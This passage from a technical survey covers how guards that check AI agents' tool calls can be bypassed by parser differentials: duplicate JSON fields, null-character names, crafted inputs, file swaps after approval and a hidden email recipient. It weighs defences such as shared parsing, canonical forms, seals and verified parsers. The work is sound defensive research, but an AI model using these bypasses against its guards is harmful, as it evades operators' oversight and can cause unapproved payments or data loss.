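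For Bash, Yang and colleagues put the witness in a file named by the environment variable `BASH_ENV`, which Bash reads before it runs a command. The witness runs in place of the command and reports it, after the text has passed through the agent's wrapper. For other programs on Windows, a stand-in records the argument vector. For a tool with structured arguments, the witness records the values that the tool's function receives. The witness adds nothing to the command itself, since extra text could cause the change that the test is meant to detect.

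Gudifu does something similar for web proxies by placing a server behind each proxy to record the requests that proxy forwards. But *The HTTP Garden* (2024) points out that a gateway's output alone does not reveal every discrepancy, and that the most significant parsing anomalies occur in the servers behind the gateway. For a tool call, the builder should therefore record both the bytes that leave the gateway and the values that reach the tool's function.

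A hop can change a command's text without changing the command. Bash, for example, reads `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` as the same word. Yang and colleagues therefore parse the text from before and after the hop with the receiver's own parser and compare the results. For Bash, they compare the operators, the words and any blocks of text written into the command. For other programs, they compare the argument vectors.

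This method matched two people's labels on all 115 pairs of sent and received texts in the test. Simple string comparison and a language model that read the same texts each misclassified 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

String comparison can also miss a real difference, as in the refund call with two amounts, where the bytes are identical. Yang and colleagues' method would miss it too, because it applies one parser to two texts rather than two parsers to one text, as the harness does. If a gateway between the guard and the executor rewrites b as b', the builder has to compare g(b) with e(b').

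### Finding the cause of a failure

When a command fails, the model may have written it wrongly or a hop may have damaged it. Yang and colleagues first have the intended shell parse the model's text without running it. If the text does not parse, the model made the error. If it parses, they send it through the witness, and any change in the command suggests that a hop damaged it. If the command arrives intact and starts another interpreter, the error lies further along.

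They measured how well this works with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance:

```
κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)
```

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two sets agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each set uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, string comparison gave the right answer for 100 of the 115 pairs above, or 87%. But both the people and the string comparison labelled most pairs as changed, so chance would produce 63% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.87 - 0.63) / (1 - 0.63), or about 0.65.

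On 102 failed commands, the method of Yang and colleagues agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77. It correctly attributed 54 of the 56 failures caused by the path, and wrongly attributed one of the other 46 to the path. The remaining disagreements were about whether the model or a later interpreter had caused an error. Attributing every failure to the path would have been right 55% of the time, but would have given a kappa of 0.

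Three language-model judges from earlier research, given the transcript of the agent's run, scored between 0 and 0.04. One attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. A newer one might guess better, but it would still have to guess because the transcript does not contain what each hop received.

The score of 0.77 may be somewhat optimistic. The two people labelled 117 failures, with a kappa of 0.79, and the researchers kept only the 102 on which they agreed. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

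Yang and colleagues also tested their method on 168 injected faults, 30 of which changed what the target program received. The method identified the correct hop for all 30 and reported no change for the other 138. A builder can similarly check a parser harness by including a pair of parsers known to differ, such as the two versions of segmentio. If the harness reports that they agree on every input, it is faulty.

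A simpler check is to run the command again in a way that skips one hop, such as from a temporary file. Yang and colleagues found that this detected all 20 failures caused by the wrapper it bypassed, but none of the 48 that arose where the shell passes arguments to a program.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a builder tests 10,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. If a share p of the generator's inputs causes one, the chance of a clean run is (1 - p)^10000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

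```
(1 - p)^10000 = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 0.0003
```

If the true rate were above 0.03%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in this run would be less than one in 20. For other large samples with no disagreements, the equivalent bound is about 3 divided by the number of inputs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million inputs with no disagreements. A rate of 0.03% could still be too high for a busy service, since it would mean 300 disagreements in a million calls.

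The bound applies only to independent inputs from one fixed distribution. It does not apply to results from a tool like Gudifu, which chooses new inputs based on earlier ones, or from a list of awkward inputs that an engineer wrote by hand. Such tests are often better at finding disagreements, but they do not estimate a rate. A random sample of recorded calls can give a bound for ordinary traffic, unless most of the calls are near-copies from a few sessions.

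A test can miss even a well-known fault if the input distribution rarely triggers it. Suppose a generator writes order numbers one digit at a time and stops after each digit with a probability of one half. Only about one number in 33,000 will have 16 digits or more, and JavaScript represents every shorter integer exactly. About three quarters of runs with 10,000 inputs would contain no number long enough to reveal the rounding in the table above. The bound of 0.03% would still be correct for inputs from this generator.

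An attacker can deliberately choose only inputs that exploit a difference, however rare those inputs are in the test. A clean result is therefore evidence about accidental disagreements, but it cannot support a claim that the policy holds for every input.

### Cedar's daily tests

Cedar's developers use differential testing to connect a proof to the code that runs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the policy engine, a production version in Rust and a shorter model in Lean. The developers prove theorems about the model, then generate random policies, data and requests and check that both versions give the same results. They test each property for six hours a day, usually with millions of inputs. AWS requires this testing before releasing a new version.

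By 2024 the comparison with the Lean model had found 10 bugs, and tests of other properties had found 11 more. Some of the 10 were parser differentials or splits. For example, the Rust engine accepted IP addresses with octal (base 8) numbers, which the model rejected. The engine and the model also measured string length in different units, and the developers eventually dropped the string-length feature because it would have confused users.

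Cedar's policy parser has no Lean model to compare it with. The developers instead write generated policies as text, parse them and check that they get the same policies back. This round-trip test found six bugs. However, the generator builds each policy as a data structure first, so the text is always well formed. The tests missed a crash on malformed policies and a case in which the parser accepted text that it should have rejected. They also missed an invalid decimal that the Rust engine accepted, because the generator was very unlikely to produce one. A generator for tool calls should therefore mutate the finished text as well as the values.

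A generator can also produce too many trivial inputs. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in Cedar's generated policies were just the constant `true` or `false`, which tested little of the engine. Disselkoen and colleagues added a second generator with more varied expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

Such generators take a lot of work. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first working draft of Cedar's generator took about six months, and that developers changed it in 39 of the 41 months after its release. Ng and colleagues derived a new generator from a formal description of valid policies and proved facts about its output, for example that at least 27% of its schemas allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, if the settings make such schemas possible. A proof like this rules out some blind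 spots but does not show that the tested programs agree on inputs the generator never produces. A generator for one tool's arguments should take much less work, because the arguments have a simpler structure than a policy language.

Cedar's tests start from requests that are already in Cedar's own form, so the builder of a guard has to test the adapter separately.

### When to repeat the tests

A result applies only to the versions and settings tested. Upgrading a parser, or the language it comes with, requires rerunning the test, even if the release notes describe only a security fix. Such a fix introduced the null-character fault in the official Go library for MCP. Changing a component's settings can have the same effect as an upgrade.

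After replacing a gateway, the builder should test the whole path as well as the gateway's parser, because the new gateway may rewrite calls or let through an ambiguity that the old one removed. A new model may write its calls in a different format, which would require a different extraction parser and a new grammar for the generator. For a shell tool, the builder should also repeat the tests after changing the operating system, the shell or the program that starts the shell.

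After a change to a tool's schema, the builder should generate new inputs and run every component that applies the schema. A change to the policy takes less work to test because the parsers still return the same values. The builder can run the new policy on the stored results, unless the adapter has changed too.

The builder should keep every input that has caused a disagreement and rerun it after each change. Cedar's developers similarly save a reduced set of generated inputs and run it with their ordinary tests. Running this set has caught bugs in new features before the daily run could find them.

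A hosted provider may change its parser without telling its customers, so calls through a provider need regular tests. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also recommend logging the call the executor receives alongside the one the guard approved. Comparing the two can reveal a disagreement that the generator never produced, but only after the call has run.

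## Making the checked call the one that runs

Testing can find disagreements between a guard and an executor, but guaranteeing that they agree on every input requires changing what the executor receives. If the executor runs the call that the guard checked instead of parsing the original text again, most of the differentials described so far cannot affect it.

### Four defences against the same inputs

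Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared several defences, assuming the attacker knows which one is in use. As before, b is the call's bytes, g is the guard's parser, e is the executor's parser and P is the set of permitted calls.

The weakest defence is a gateway that parses each call once, checks it and forwards the original bytes. This puts all the checking in one place, but the executor still parses the bytes itself. The guard has established that its own parse, g(b), is in P, but that does not constrain the executor's parse, e(b).

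Stricter validation has the same flaw. A guard that checks g(b) against the tool's schema accepts fewer calls, but the schema constrains only the guard's version of the call. In the refund call with two amounts, the guard's parser discards 4000 before the validator runs, so the validator receives an ordinary refund of 40.

The guard can also parse the bytes with a second parser, h, and deny the call if g(b) and h(b) differ. This secures the agreement condition only if h reads every text as the executor does. One test paired two settings of Python's parser, one keeping the first copy of a repeated name and the other keeping the last. This pair caught repeated names but missed names ending in a null character, because both settings treat such a name as a separate field. Replacing one setting with the old version of segmentio, which ignores the null character, caught those too. Neither pair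 helped a filter that searches the raw text for a forbidden word, because the parsers in each pair decode escapes the same way. A builder could use the executor's own code as h, but then every upgrade of the executor has to reach the guard at the same moment.

The strongest defence is a shared parse. One component parses the bytes, the guard checks the resulting object, and the tool runs that same object. The executed call is then g(b), which the proof about the policy already covers.

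The table gives the number of inputs that got an unapproved action past each defence.

| Defence | Repeated names (6 inputs) | Null character after a name (2) | Escaped word, raw-text filter (1) | Crafted inputs (7,412) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Forward the original bytes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Strict validation | 6 | 2 | 1 | 352 |
| Compare Python (first copy) with Python (last copy) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
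| Compare Python (last copy) with old segmentio | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not reported |
| Shared parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crafted inputs combine changes to names, values and numbers. The first three counts in the last column come from pairing a guard that keeps the first copy of a repeated name with a Python executor that keeps the last. The 361 successes depend on the mix of inputs and on the pairing, so they are not a rate for real traffic. With the shared parse, no crafted input succeeded in any of six pairings, whose executors included Go and two official MCP libraries. The shared parse also blocked none of the 1,120 ordinary calls the researchers had collected from commercial models, and it filled in a default that 200 of them omitted.

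Within one process, there is no second parser to disagree with the first. This argument does not depend on the sample, though the count of zero on 7,412 inputs supports it. The count alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### What the shared parse must include

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also removed parts of their design one at a time to find out which were necessary.

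The parser has to drop every field that the approved schema does not declare. When it didn't, 48 of the crafted inputs got through to an executor that used the old segmentio. Each contained a field name ending in a null character. The guard kept this as an unknown field, and the executor then merged it with the real one. Another 48 got through when the parser dropped undeclared fields only at the top level and the researchers placed the same inputs inside a nested object.

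If an argument contains JSON text, the same component has to parse that text too. When it left the text as a string, between 100 and 148 of the crafted inputs got through, depending on the executor. So did all 154 strings in which models had copied disguised names or escapes from a document. The operator has to mark which arguments hold JSON, because none of the surveyed schemas marks them.

Dropping undeclared fields also defeated the malicious tool server described earlier, which had added a field to a familiar tool to collect private data. The shared parse removed the field from 190 recorded calls, and the server then rejected them because its own schema required the field. The operator would therefore notice a failure instead of losing data silently. A legitimate update that adds a required field would cause the same failure until someone approves the new schema.

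The prototype has gaps that a builder would need to fill. It does not check types, so an amount written as the text "4500" reaches the policy as text unless a validator rejects it. It also does not follow `oneOf` or `anyOf`, the schema keywords for alternatives. The object has to stay unchanged after the guard approves it, so any schema coercion has to happen before the check.

### Sending the approved call to another process

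If the guard runs in a gateway and the tool runs in another process, the guard has to write the approved call as bytes and the executor has to parse them. Safety then depends on the round-trip condition, which requires the executor to recover exactly the call that the guard wrote.

A canonical form makes this easier, because the executor's parser has to handle only one spelling of each call. RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, a 2020 document also known as RFC 8785, defines one for JSON. It sorts the fields of each object by name, writes numbers and strings by JavaScript's rules, and accepts only data that fits I-JSON, the stricter format that forbids repeated names. Suppose a guard that keeps first copies approves the refund with two amounts:

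```
received:   {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 40, "amount": 4000}
approved:   refund of 40 on order A17
forwarded:  {"arguments":{"amount":40,"order_id":"A17"},"id":"call_1","name":"refund"}
```

The executor now finds only one amount, though it may be the wrong one. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend rejecting calls with repeated names, names that contain a null character or differ only in letter case, or numbers that change in a round trip.

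Parsers can still recover different calls from the same canonical JSON. If an object has both `amount` and `Amount`, its canonical form keeps both names, and a Go executor that ignores letter case would merge them. Dropping undeclared fields before the guard writes the call removes the extra name. Order numbers above 2^53 still have to be sent as strings. JavaScript's rules also write 500.0 as `500`, the form that caused an error in AWS's gateway. The builder still has to test that the executor's parser recovers the approved calls, but on a much smaller set of texts.

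The guard also has to protect the bytes on the way. A message authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for an altered message. The guard can compute the tag over the canonical call, including its ID, and send it along:

```
tag = MAC(key, forwarded call)
```

The executor checks the tag before it parses anything, runs the call only under that ID, and tags the result the same way. In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, this seal fixed the confusion over call IDs and stopped the forbidden deletion in every case. Without it, repeated names inserted after the guard took effect on five of six executors, and most forged results reached the model.

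Anyone who holds the key can forge a seal. An exact copy of a sealed call can also run again while the seal is valid, unless the executor records which seals it has used. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this second weakness in a different system. An early version of that system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making each approval single-use raised the figure to 100%.

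### Why a hash of the original bytes does not help

Some designs tie an approval to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes. Suppose the guard approves the refund with two amounts, hashes the original bytes and forwards them. The executor receives the same bytes, so it computes the same hash and then pays 4000. The hash would detect replaced text, but a parser differential occurs when the guard and the executor read the same text differently.

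Hashing the guard's parsed call is no better if the executor only checks that the hash is genuine. The executor also has to check that the hash matches the call it is about to run. RFC Editor describes sending data in its original form while both ends hash the canonical form. For the refund, the executor would parse the original text, get 4000, write that call in canonical form and hash it. The result would not match the guard's hash for 40, so the executor would reject the call.

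This ensures the agreement condition only if the executor hashes the same value it passes to the tool. If it uses a separate library for the hash, and that library keeps the first copy of a repeated name, the hashes match but the tool still pays 4000. Sending the canonical call itself is simpler, because the executor never receives the original text.

### Delivering a command past a faulty parser

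A shared parse of the JSON does not cover a shell command inside a string, which later hops still parse and may change.

Yang and colleagues built INTACT to repair such changes. An engineer first measures which hops of a launcher alter commands. INTACT then delivers each command through a channel that the faulty hop does not parse, or refuses to run it. Of 30 calls that the researchers had deliberately damaged, INTACT restored 17 and refused the other 13, in which the target program itself misparsed its arguments. Adding another layer of quotes to every argument works less well, because the next parser may change those quotes too. That method restored only 3 of the 30 calls.

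| How the agent starts the command | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Bash launcher on Windows | Merges backslashes and cuts long commands | Put the command in a file and have Bash read the file |
| `cmd.exe` | Stops at the first line break | Refuse commands with several lines |
| PowerShell 5.1 starting another program | Loses quotes, splits or drops arguments | Escape each argument by the other program's rules |
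| Command added to PowerShell's own command line | Loses quotes at two hops | Escape the arguments, then encode the whole script |
| Typing into an interactive Bash session | Expands exclamation marks and tabs | Switch both features off first |

When no unparsed channel exists, as between PowerShell 5.1 and another program, INTACT has to write text that the receiving parser will turn back into the right value. For the commit message used earlier, the steps are:

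```
intended message:       Fix "total" label
written by INTACT:      Fix \"total\" label
Git's command line:     "Fix \"total\" label"
message Git receives:   Fix "total" label
```

PowerShell adds the outer quotes, and Git's parser removes them along with the backslashes. The round-trip condition applies here too, with INTACT as the serializer and Git's parser as e.

To measure the benefit, Yang and colleagues used pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text. They looked at 173 pairs in which a hop had changed a command and only the task with the awkward text had failed. When they replayed the same actions with the repair, 137 of the failed tasks (79.2%) passed. As a control, they replayed 187 pairs in which no hop had changed anything, and none passed. Most of the 36 remaining failures had causes other than delivery. In 22, the task failed at an action that no hop had changed, and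 in 12 the agent had given up after a misleading error message. Only two involved commands that INTACT could not rewrite.

A launcher with two faulty hops needs both repaired. In the earlier example of 69 failures on such a launcher, repairing only the later hop recovered none, while repairing both recovered all 69. Showing the agent how its command had changed, without repairing the path, made no significant difference.

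A repair can also hide a command from the guard, if INTACT puts the command in a file and the guard checks only the instruction to read that file. Yang and colleagues therefore require permission rules to check the original command, as the rules in the Claude Code version do. The file must also stay the same between the check and the run. In an early version of Jing's system, an approval covered the stated intent but not the file, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the new one. The later version hashes the file's exact bytes at approval and again before running it, which detects the swap because the bytes change.

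The guard may parse a command differently from Bash, even when Bash receives the command the model wrote. A policy about what commands do therefore still needs an argument vector or a restricted subset of the shell's language.

### Designs that approve a canonical action

Several recent systems convert each call into a standard record, often called a canonical action, and tie the approval to that record. The resulting guarantee depends on whether the executor runs the record or parses the original call again.

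*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a component that converts a proposed action into canonical form, hashes it and decides whether to permit it. The executor must refuse any action without an approval for the matching hash. In one part of the design, the component forwards the canonical action to the executor, which therefore does not parse the original. Elsewhere, the component returns only a decision and a hash. The executor then gets the call by another route and must compute the hash from its own parsed version.

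In Fatmi's worked example, three versions of an email request share one canonical form, although one has an extra space at the end of the message and an additional field. An executor that ran that version instead of the canonical form would send text that the guard had not checked. The extra space is harmless, but a rule that discarded a currency field in the same way would not be. In Fatmi's tests, the executor blocked all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without an approval, which shows that it requires approval but not that it reads calls as the guard does.

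*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) binds the approval to the value as the receiving program will interpret it. For a shell command, trusted code writes the argument vector, the environment and the working directory, and raw command text from untrusted sources never runs. For a database query, the approval covers the parsed statement, its parameters and the state of the database's schema. The guard rejects fields that the policy does not classify. This design comes closest to including every later parser in e, but each adapter must correctly predict what its shell, database or repository will do. Santos-Grueiro leaves it to whoever writes the adapter to make those checks complete.

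In 400 trials with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 trials, 73 ended with output that the system could not parse and 61 with a proposed effect that it did not authorize. In the remaining 35, an authorized action ran but did not complete the task.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) places a trusted program between the agent and the operating system. The program shows a person what an action will do, based on the action itself rather than the agent's description, and blocks any action whose hash differs from the approved one. The shell still has to parse an approved command, however, so a matching hash does not guarantee that the program analyzed the command correctly. To address this, the program labels an action "uninspectable" if its analysis cannot classify it. Weng implements the analysis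 and the hash check in a prototype, but assumes that every action passes through it and that the agent cannot tamper with the display.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that avoids parsing the agent's text a second time. The gateway converts the call into a canonical record, stores it and asks the user to approve it on a phone. The phone signs a hash of the record, and the gateway then executes the stored record. Only the receiving service, such as a mail server, has to parse what the gateway writes. The paper also audits ten existing agent runtimes. The link between approval and action was measurable in eight of them, and in four of those the action could still be changed after approval.

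### What an approval screen should show

A person who approves a call relies on the parser behind the screen. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out that showing the raw text does not solve this, because people easily overlook a repeated name or an escaped letter. A screen built from the approved schema leaves out any field the schema does not declare. The screen should therefore show the call that will run, with every field, including defaults the model left out.

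Kodathala and colleagues add that two different calls must never produce the same screen, just as a serializer must never write two different calls as the same bytes. A screen that cut off a long recipient address would break this rule, because calls that differed only in the hidden part would look identical. Any explanation from the agent belongs in a separate area, marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse an agent's tool calls. In one example, a user asked the agent to email a report, and the agent added a hidden recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card generated from the call. Across all the attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly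 because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the result may not carry over to a tired employee with many requests to review. In simulations of a human approver, flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

An action can still be hard to judge from a complete and accurate screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a screen organized around the consequence of the pending action with a log that contained the same evidence. Reviewers who used the screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, although the sample was too small to show whether the difference in approvals was real.

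An approval of the exact call can also go out of date. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls it "stale consent" when the same call has a different effect by the time it runs, for example because a default has changed. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a change in the relevant state cancels the approval. If a user approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the user has to approve the payment again.

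### What the log should record

An auditor cannot tell from a log of decisions what ran. Fatmi's log deliberately excludes executions, and Fatmi acknowledges that it does not prove later systems complied with the decisions. The auditor therefore also needs the original bytes, the approved canonical call and the executed call, all recorded under one call ID. The approved and executed calls should be identical.

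The choice of seal affects what can be proved from the log. The guard and the executor share the key for a message authentication code, so either could have produced a given tag. If a dispute might involve an outsider, the approver needs a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key but only the holder of the private key can create. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the phone provides a signature, which proves that the phone signed the hash but not what its screen displayed at the time.

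A log can also lose records. Jing's log silently lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A builder should test the log under realistic load, because a call whose record is missing looks the same as a call that never happened.

### Compatibility, refusals and keys

Sharing a parse is easy when the guard and the tools run in one program, because the developer only has to pass the parsed object from the guard to the tool. It is harder with tool servers that other people maintain, since an ordinary MCP server will not check a seal. The builder can put a small program next to the server that checks the seal and forwards the call, but the server still parses what that program sends. The round-trip condition therefore has to hold for this last step too, and the program should be the only way to reach the server.

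How often a guard refuses calls depends heavily on what it has to interpret. The shared parse blocked no ordinary calls in its test because those calls were already well formed. Jing's system, which governs commands and file operations, denied 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Weng's analysis of shell commands marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as uninspectable, the highest rate of the three, mostly because they used programs that were not on its trusted list. It also let 10.0% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary programs pass without a prompt, all involving programs on that list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. Structured tools avoid much of this trade-off because the guard does not have to determine what a command does.

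The added delay is usually small. Faramesh took a median of about 2 milliseconds per decision on one computer. The three published versions of INTACT added between 2 and 396 milliseconds per call. The slowest started a new PowerShell process for each call.

If all tool servers share one key, a compromised server can forge approved calls to every other server, so each guard-executor pair should have its own key. The operator has to replace keys without interrupting calls in progress. The executor has to store the IDs of used calls for as long as their seals remain valid. If it loses those IDs in a restart, it should reject every seal issued before the restart, or a copied refund call could run a second time.

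## Proving the parser correct, or checking effects instead of text

A guard that forwards an approved call in canonical form still relies on its own parser, its serializer and the executor's parser. Shivakumar and colleagues, for example, leave such code unproved in Agenra. A builder can reduce the amount of code that must be trusted by proving the parser and serializer correct. That helps less with shell commands, whose effects depend on more than their text. A guard can instead run the command where its changes can be undone, observe its effects and apply the policy to them.

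### Soundness, completeness and non-malleability

To be useful here, a grammar has to define what each text means as well as which texts are valid. Write b ~ a if the grammar allows the bytes b as a spelling of the value a. A parser p can then have two properties:

```
soundness:      if p(b) = a, then b ~ a
completeness:   if b ~ a, then p(b) = a
```

A parser is sound if it returns only values that the grammar allows for the text. It is complete if it returns a value whenever the grammar allows that value for the text. If the guard's parser and the executor's parser are both sound and complete for the same grammar, they agree on every input. When one parser returns a value, soundness means the grammar allows it, so completeness means the other parser returns it too. This argument fails if the grammar covers only syntax. For example, the usual JSON grammar accepts a refund with two amount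 fields but doesn't define which one counts.

With a serializer s, two further properties matter:

```
round trip:         p(s(a)) = a
non-malleability:   if p(b) = a and p(b') = a, then b = b'
```

Non-malleability means that each value has only one accepted encoding. The round trip does not imply it, as a toy format shows:

```
refund = "refund " amount
amount = digit, or digit followed by amount
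digit  = any character from "0" to "9"
Reading:  take the amount as a whole number.
Writing:  write the amount without leading zeros.
```

The serializer writes an amount of 40 as `refund 40`, and the parser reads that back as 40. The same is true of every other amount, so the round trip holds. But the parser also reads `refund 040` as 40, so the format is malleable. The round-trip property doesn't rule this out because it covers only texts that the serializer writes, and the serializer never writes a leading zero.

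If a guard discards the original bytes and forwards s(g(b)), only the round-trip property needs to hold, with the executor's parser in place of p. For example, when the guard receives `refund 040`, it forwards `refund 40`, and the executor pays 40.

If the guard forwards the original bytes, the round trip is not enough. Suppose the executor treats a leading zero as the mark of an octal number, as some programming languages do. It reads every text the serializer writes correctly, but it reads `refund 040` as 32. A guard whose parser rejected leading zeros would deny that call. More generally, suppose the guard's parser is non-malleable and g(b) = a. The guard's own round trip gives g(s(a)) = a, so b and s(a) must be the same bytes. If the executor also passes the round trip, then

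```
e(b) = e(s(a)) = a = g(b)
```

This is the agreement condition. The guard can therefore forward exactly what it received if its parser is non-malleable and round trips through both parsers succeed.

Non-malleability also matters wherever software compares bytes instead of values. Suppose an executor prevents double payment by storing a hash of each text it has run. It would pay both `refund 40` and `refund 040`, because the two texts have different hashes even though they mean the same refund.

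### How EverParse obtains these theorems

EverParse is a library and generator of verified parsers written in F*, a programming language whose types can express theorems. It starts from small parsers, such as one for a four-byte integer, each with its own proof. Functions called combinators join these into larger parsers, and the library includes proofs that the joined parser keeps the properties of its parts. For example, combining two non-malleable parsers gives a non-malleable parser for pairs. These parsers are mathematical definitions and too slow for real use, so EverParse also provides efficient code with a proof that it returns the same results.

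In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), an EverParse parser is defined to return a value and the number of bytes it used, and non-malleability covers only those bytes. A guard that forwards the original text must therefore also reject any call with leftover bytes, since the executor might read them.

A format can place two values side by side only if the parser for the first value can tell where that value ends. This requirement is called the prefix property, and it means that later bytes must not change the result. Amounts in the toy format lack this property, because another digit turns 4 into 40. The partial parser read a count of 12 as 1 when the connection failed for the same reason. Binary formats often avoid this problem by giving a value's length before the value.

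Ramananandro and colleagues applied the method to CBOR, a binary format with a data model similar to JSON's. An integer in CBOR begins with a byte that can specify one, two, four or eight further bytes, so the number 40 has four encodings. An object's fields can also appear in any order. CBOR's deterministic form allows only the shortest encoding of each number and requires field names in sorted order. Ramananandro and colleagues were the first to prove that this form is non-malleable. Because each name must come strictly after the previous one, the form also excludes repeated names, a problem that CBOR inherited from JSON.

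EverCDDL generates parsers and serializers from a schema, with proofs of round-trip correctness and non-malleability. It rejects schemas with overlapping alternatives, such as one that accepts either a whole number or any value. Under that schema, a program could store 42 as "any value", write it out, and get it back as "whole number", because the parser tries that alternative first. Alternatives can also overlap in a tool schema that uses `oneOf`, and the developer usually has no software to check for this.

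The proofs took a lot of work. The CBOR library has about 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 lines of implementation and proof, and EverCDDL has another 6,000 and 23,000. A server using 24 cores checks the library in 10 minutes and EverCDDL in half an hour. Users of the generator write only the schema.

For small messages, the resulting C code is about as fast as ordinary code. Reading a record of eight numbers took 3.3 microseconds, compared with 1.9 and 3.8 for two unverified libraries. Writing the record took about twice as long as with either library, partly because the verified serializer keeps fields in order. Looking up keys in a map of 8,000 entries took about half as long, since the search can stop early in sorted data. These differences would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a call.

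The library does not support floating-point numbers, so a refund tool would have to express amounts in whole cents. MCP messages use JSON, so a builder can use CBOR only between two programs they control, such as a guard and a small program in front of the tool.

### Other verified parsers

Narcissus, a combinator library for the proof assistant Coq, also produces parsers and serializers with proofs. According to Ramananandro and colleagues, it generates OCaml code instead of low-level C and does not prove non-malleability. They also describe Vest, a generator for Rust, which did not support recursive formats in early 2025. JSON and CBOR are recursive because a list can contain another list. *VUPER* (2026), which presents a verified parser for a compact binary encoding, mentions an earlier verified parser for a related encoding that also lacks a proof of unique encodings. A builder therefore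 cannot tell from the word "verified" which of the theorems above have been proved for a parser.

A developer can also prove one program that takes the grammar as input, instead of joining proved parts. Blaudeau and Shankar (2020) do this in *A Verified Packrat Parser Interpreter for Parsing Expression Grammars*. In these grammars, a choice tries its alternatives in order and keeps the first that matches, so a text never has two meanings. CakeML, a verified compiler, uses a similar verified interpreter to read the programs it compiles. Blaudeau and Shankar also point out that the parser was one of the few identifiable weaknesses of CompCert, another verified compiler. A verified policy engine that gets its input from an unproved adapter has a similar weakness.

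### A policy decision written as a parser

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, use EverParse for the decision itself. Their guard for web requests writes the user's role, the request and up to eight rules into a 75-byte record. They define a format in which a record is valid exactly when the user is below a rate limit and at least one rule permits the request, so parsing the record and making the decision are the same step. EverParse generates almost 4,000 lines of C from a 245-line specification and proves them correct with an automatic prover. The proof holds whatever the rules contain, so an administrator can change a rule without a new proof.

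The verified code for reading requests was a response to faults in commercial firewalls, including one in which two components simplified the same web address differently. It compares each address byte for byte with a fixed list, without simplifying it first, and rejects anything not on the list. If a resource's address can be spelled two ways, the operator has to list both.

Automating the proof requires restricting the policy language. Rules cannot contain wildcards, and the prover needs much more memory as the number of rules grows, from about 1.3 gigabytes for 8 rules to 21 for 24. It ran out of memory with 32. Splitting the rules into groups avoids this but requires more unproved code to combine the results.

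A short block of unproved code also copies the fields into the record, and a proof on paper connects the record's format to the intended decision. The gap is larger for tool calls, because the verified code passes the request body to the application as unparsed bytes, and an MCP call over HTTP carries its arguments in that body. A rule about refund amounts would also need a verified parser for those arguments.

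### Verified JSON parsers

The most complete theorem comes from EthanTheMaster, in *fstar-json-parser*, a JSON parser written and proved in F*. It turns a text into a parse tree, and a function called `render_json` turns a tree back into text. In simplified notation, the two main results are:

```
if parse(b) succeeds, then render(parse(b)) = b
for every tree t, parse(render(t)) = t
```

The parser therefore accepts exactly the valid JSON texts, and no two texts produce the same tree. This is non-malleability for trees, but a tree preserves every detail of the text, including spaces, so `{"amount": 40}` and `{"amount":40}` have different trees although they request the same refund. If a call contains two amounts, its tree contains both. The parser does not decode strings, convert numbers or look up fields by name. Unproved code must do this afterwards, and most differentials between JSON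 libraries arise in those steps.

*Theory Json_Parser*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, is written for the proof assistant Isabelle. It takes tokens such as "string" and "number" as input, so other code must first divide the characters into tokens. FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, offers a JSON library with a proof of safe memory use. That proof rules out crashes and some security holes, but not parser differentials.

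A builder who wants to prove what a call means could therefore start with a narrower format than JSON. For the refund tool, the format might allow `order_id` and `amount` once each, in that order, with no spaces, unnecessary escapes or fractions. Every text in this format is also valid JSON, so an ordinary executor can read it. The guard can then use a verified serializer to write approved calls in this format.

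### What a parser proof still trusts

A proof shows that code matches its specification, so an error in the specification passes into the code. When Ramananandro and colleagues generated parsers for a standard on signed messages, they had to correct the schema published with the standard because it differed from the standard's text in two places. JSON's standard is also a poor specification for this purpose because it defines many details loosely, as an article on seriot.ch (2016) notes. Two parsers could each be proved to conform to it and still return different values for the same input.

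The proof also depends on the compiler being correct. EverParse's output is translated from F* to C and then compiled, and Iammongkol and colleagues list both the EverParse tools and the compiler among what they trust. Compiler errors are rare compared with parsing errors, so most builders can probably accept this risk.

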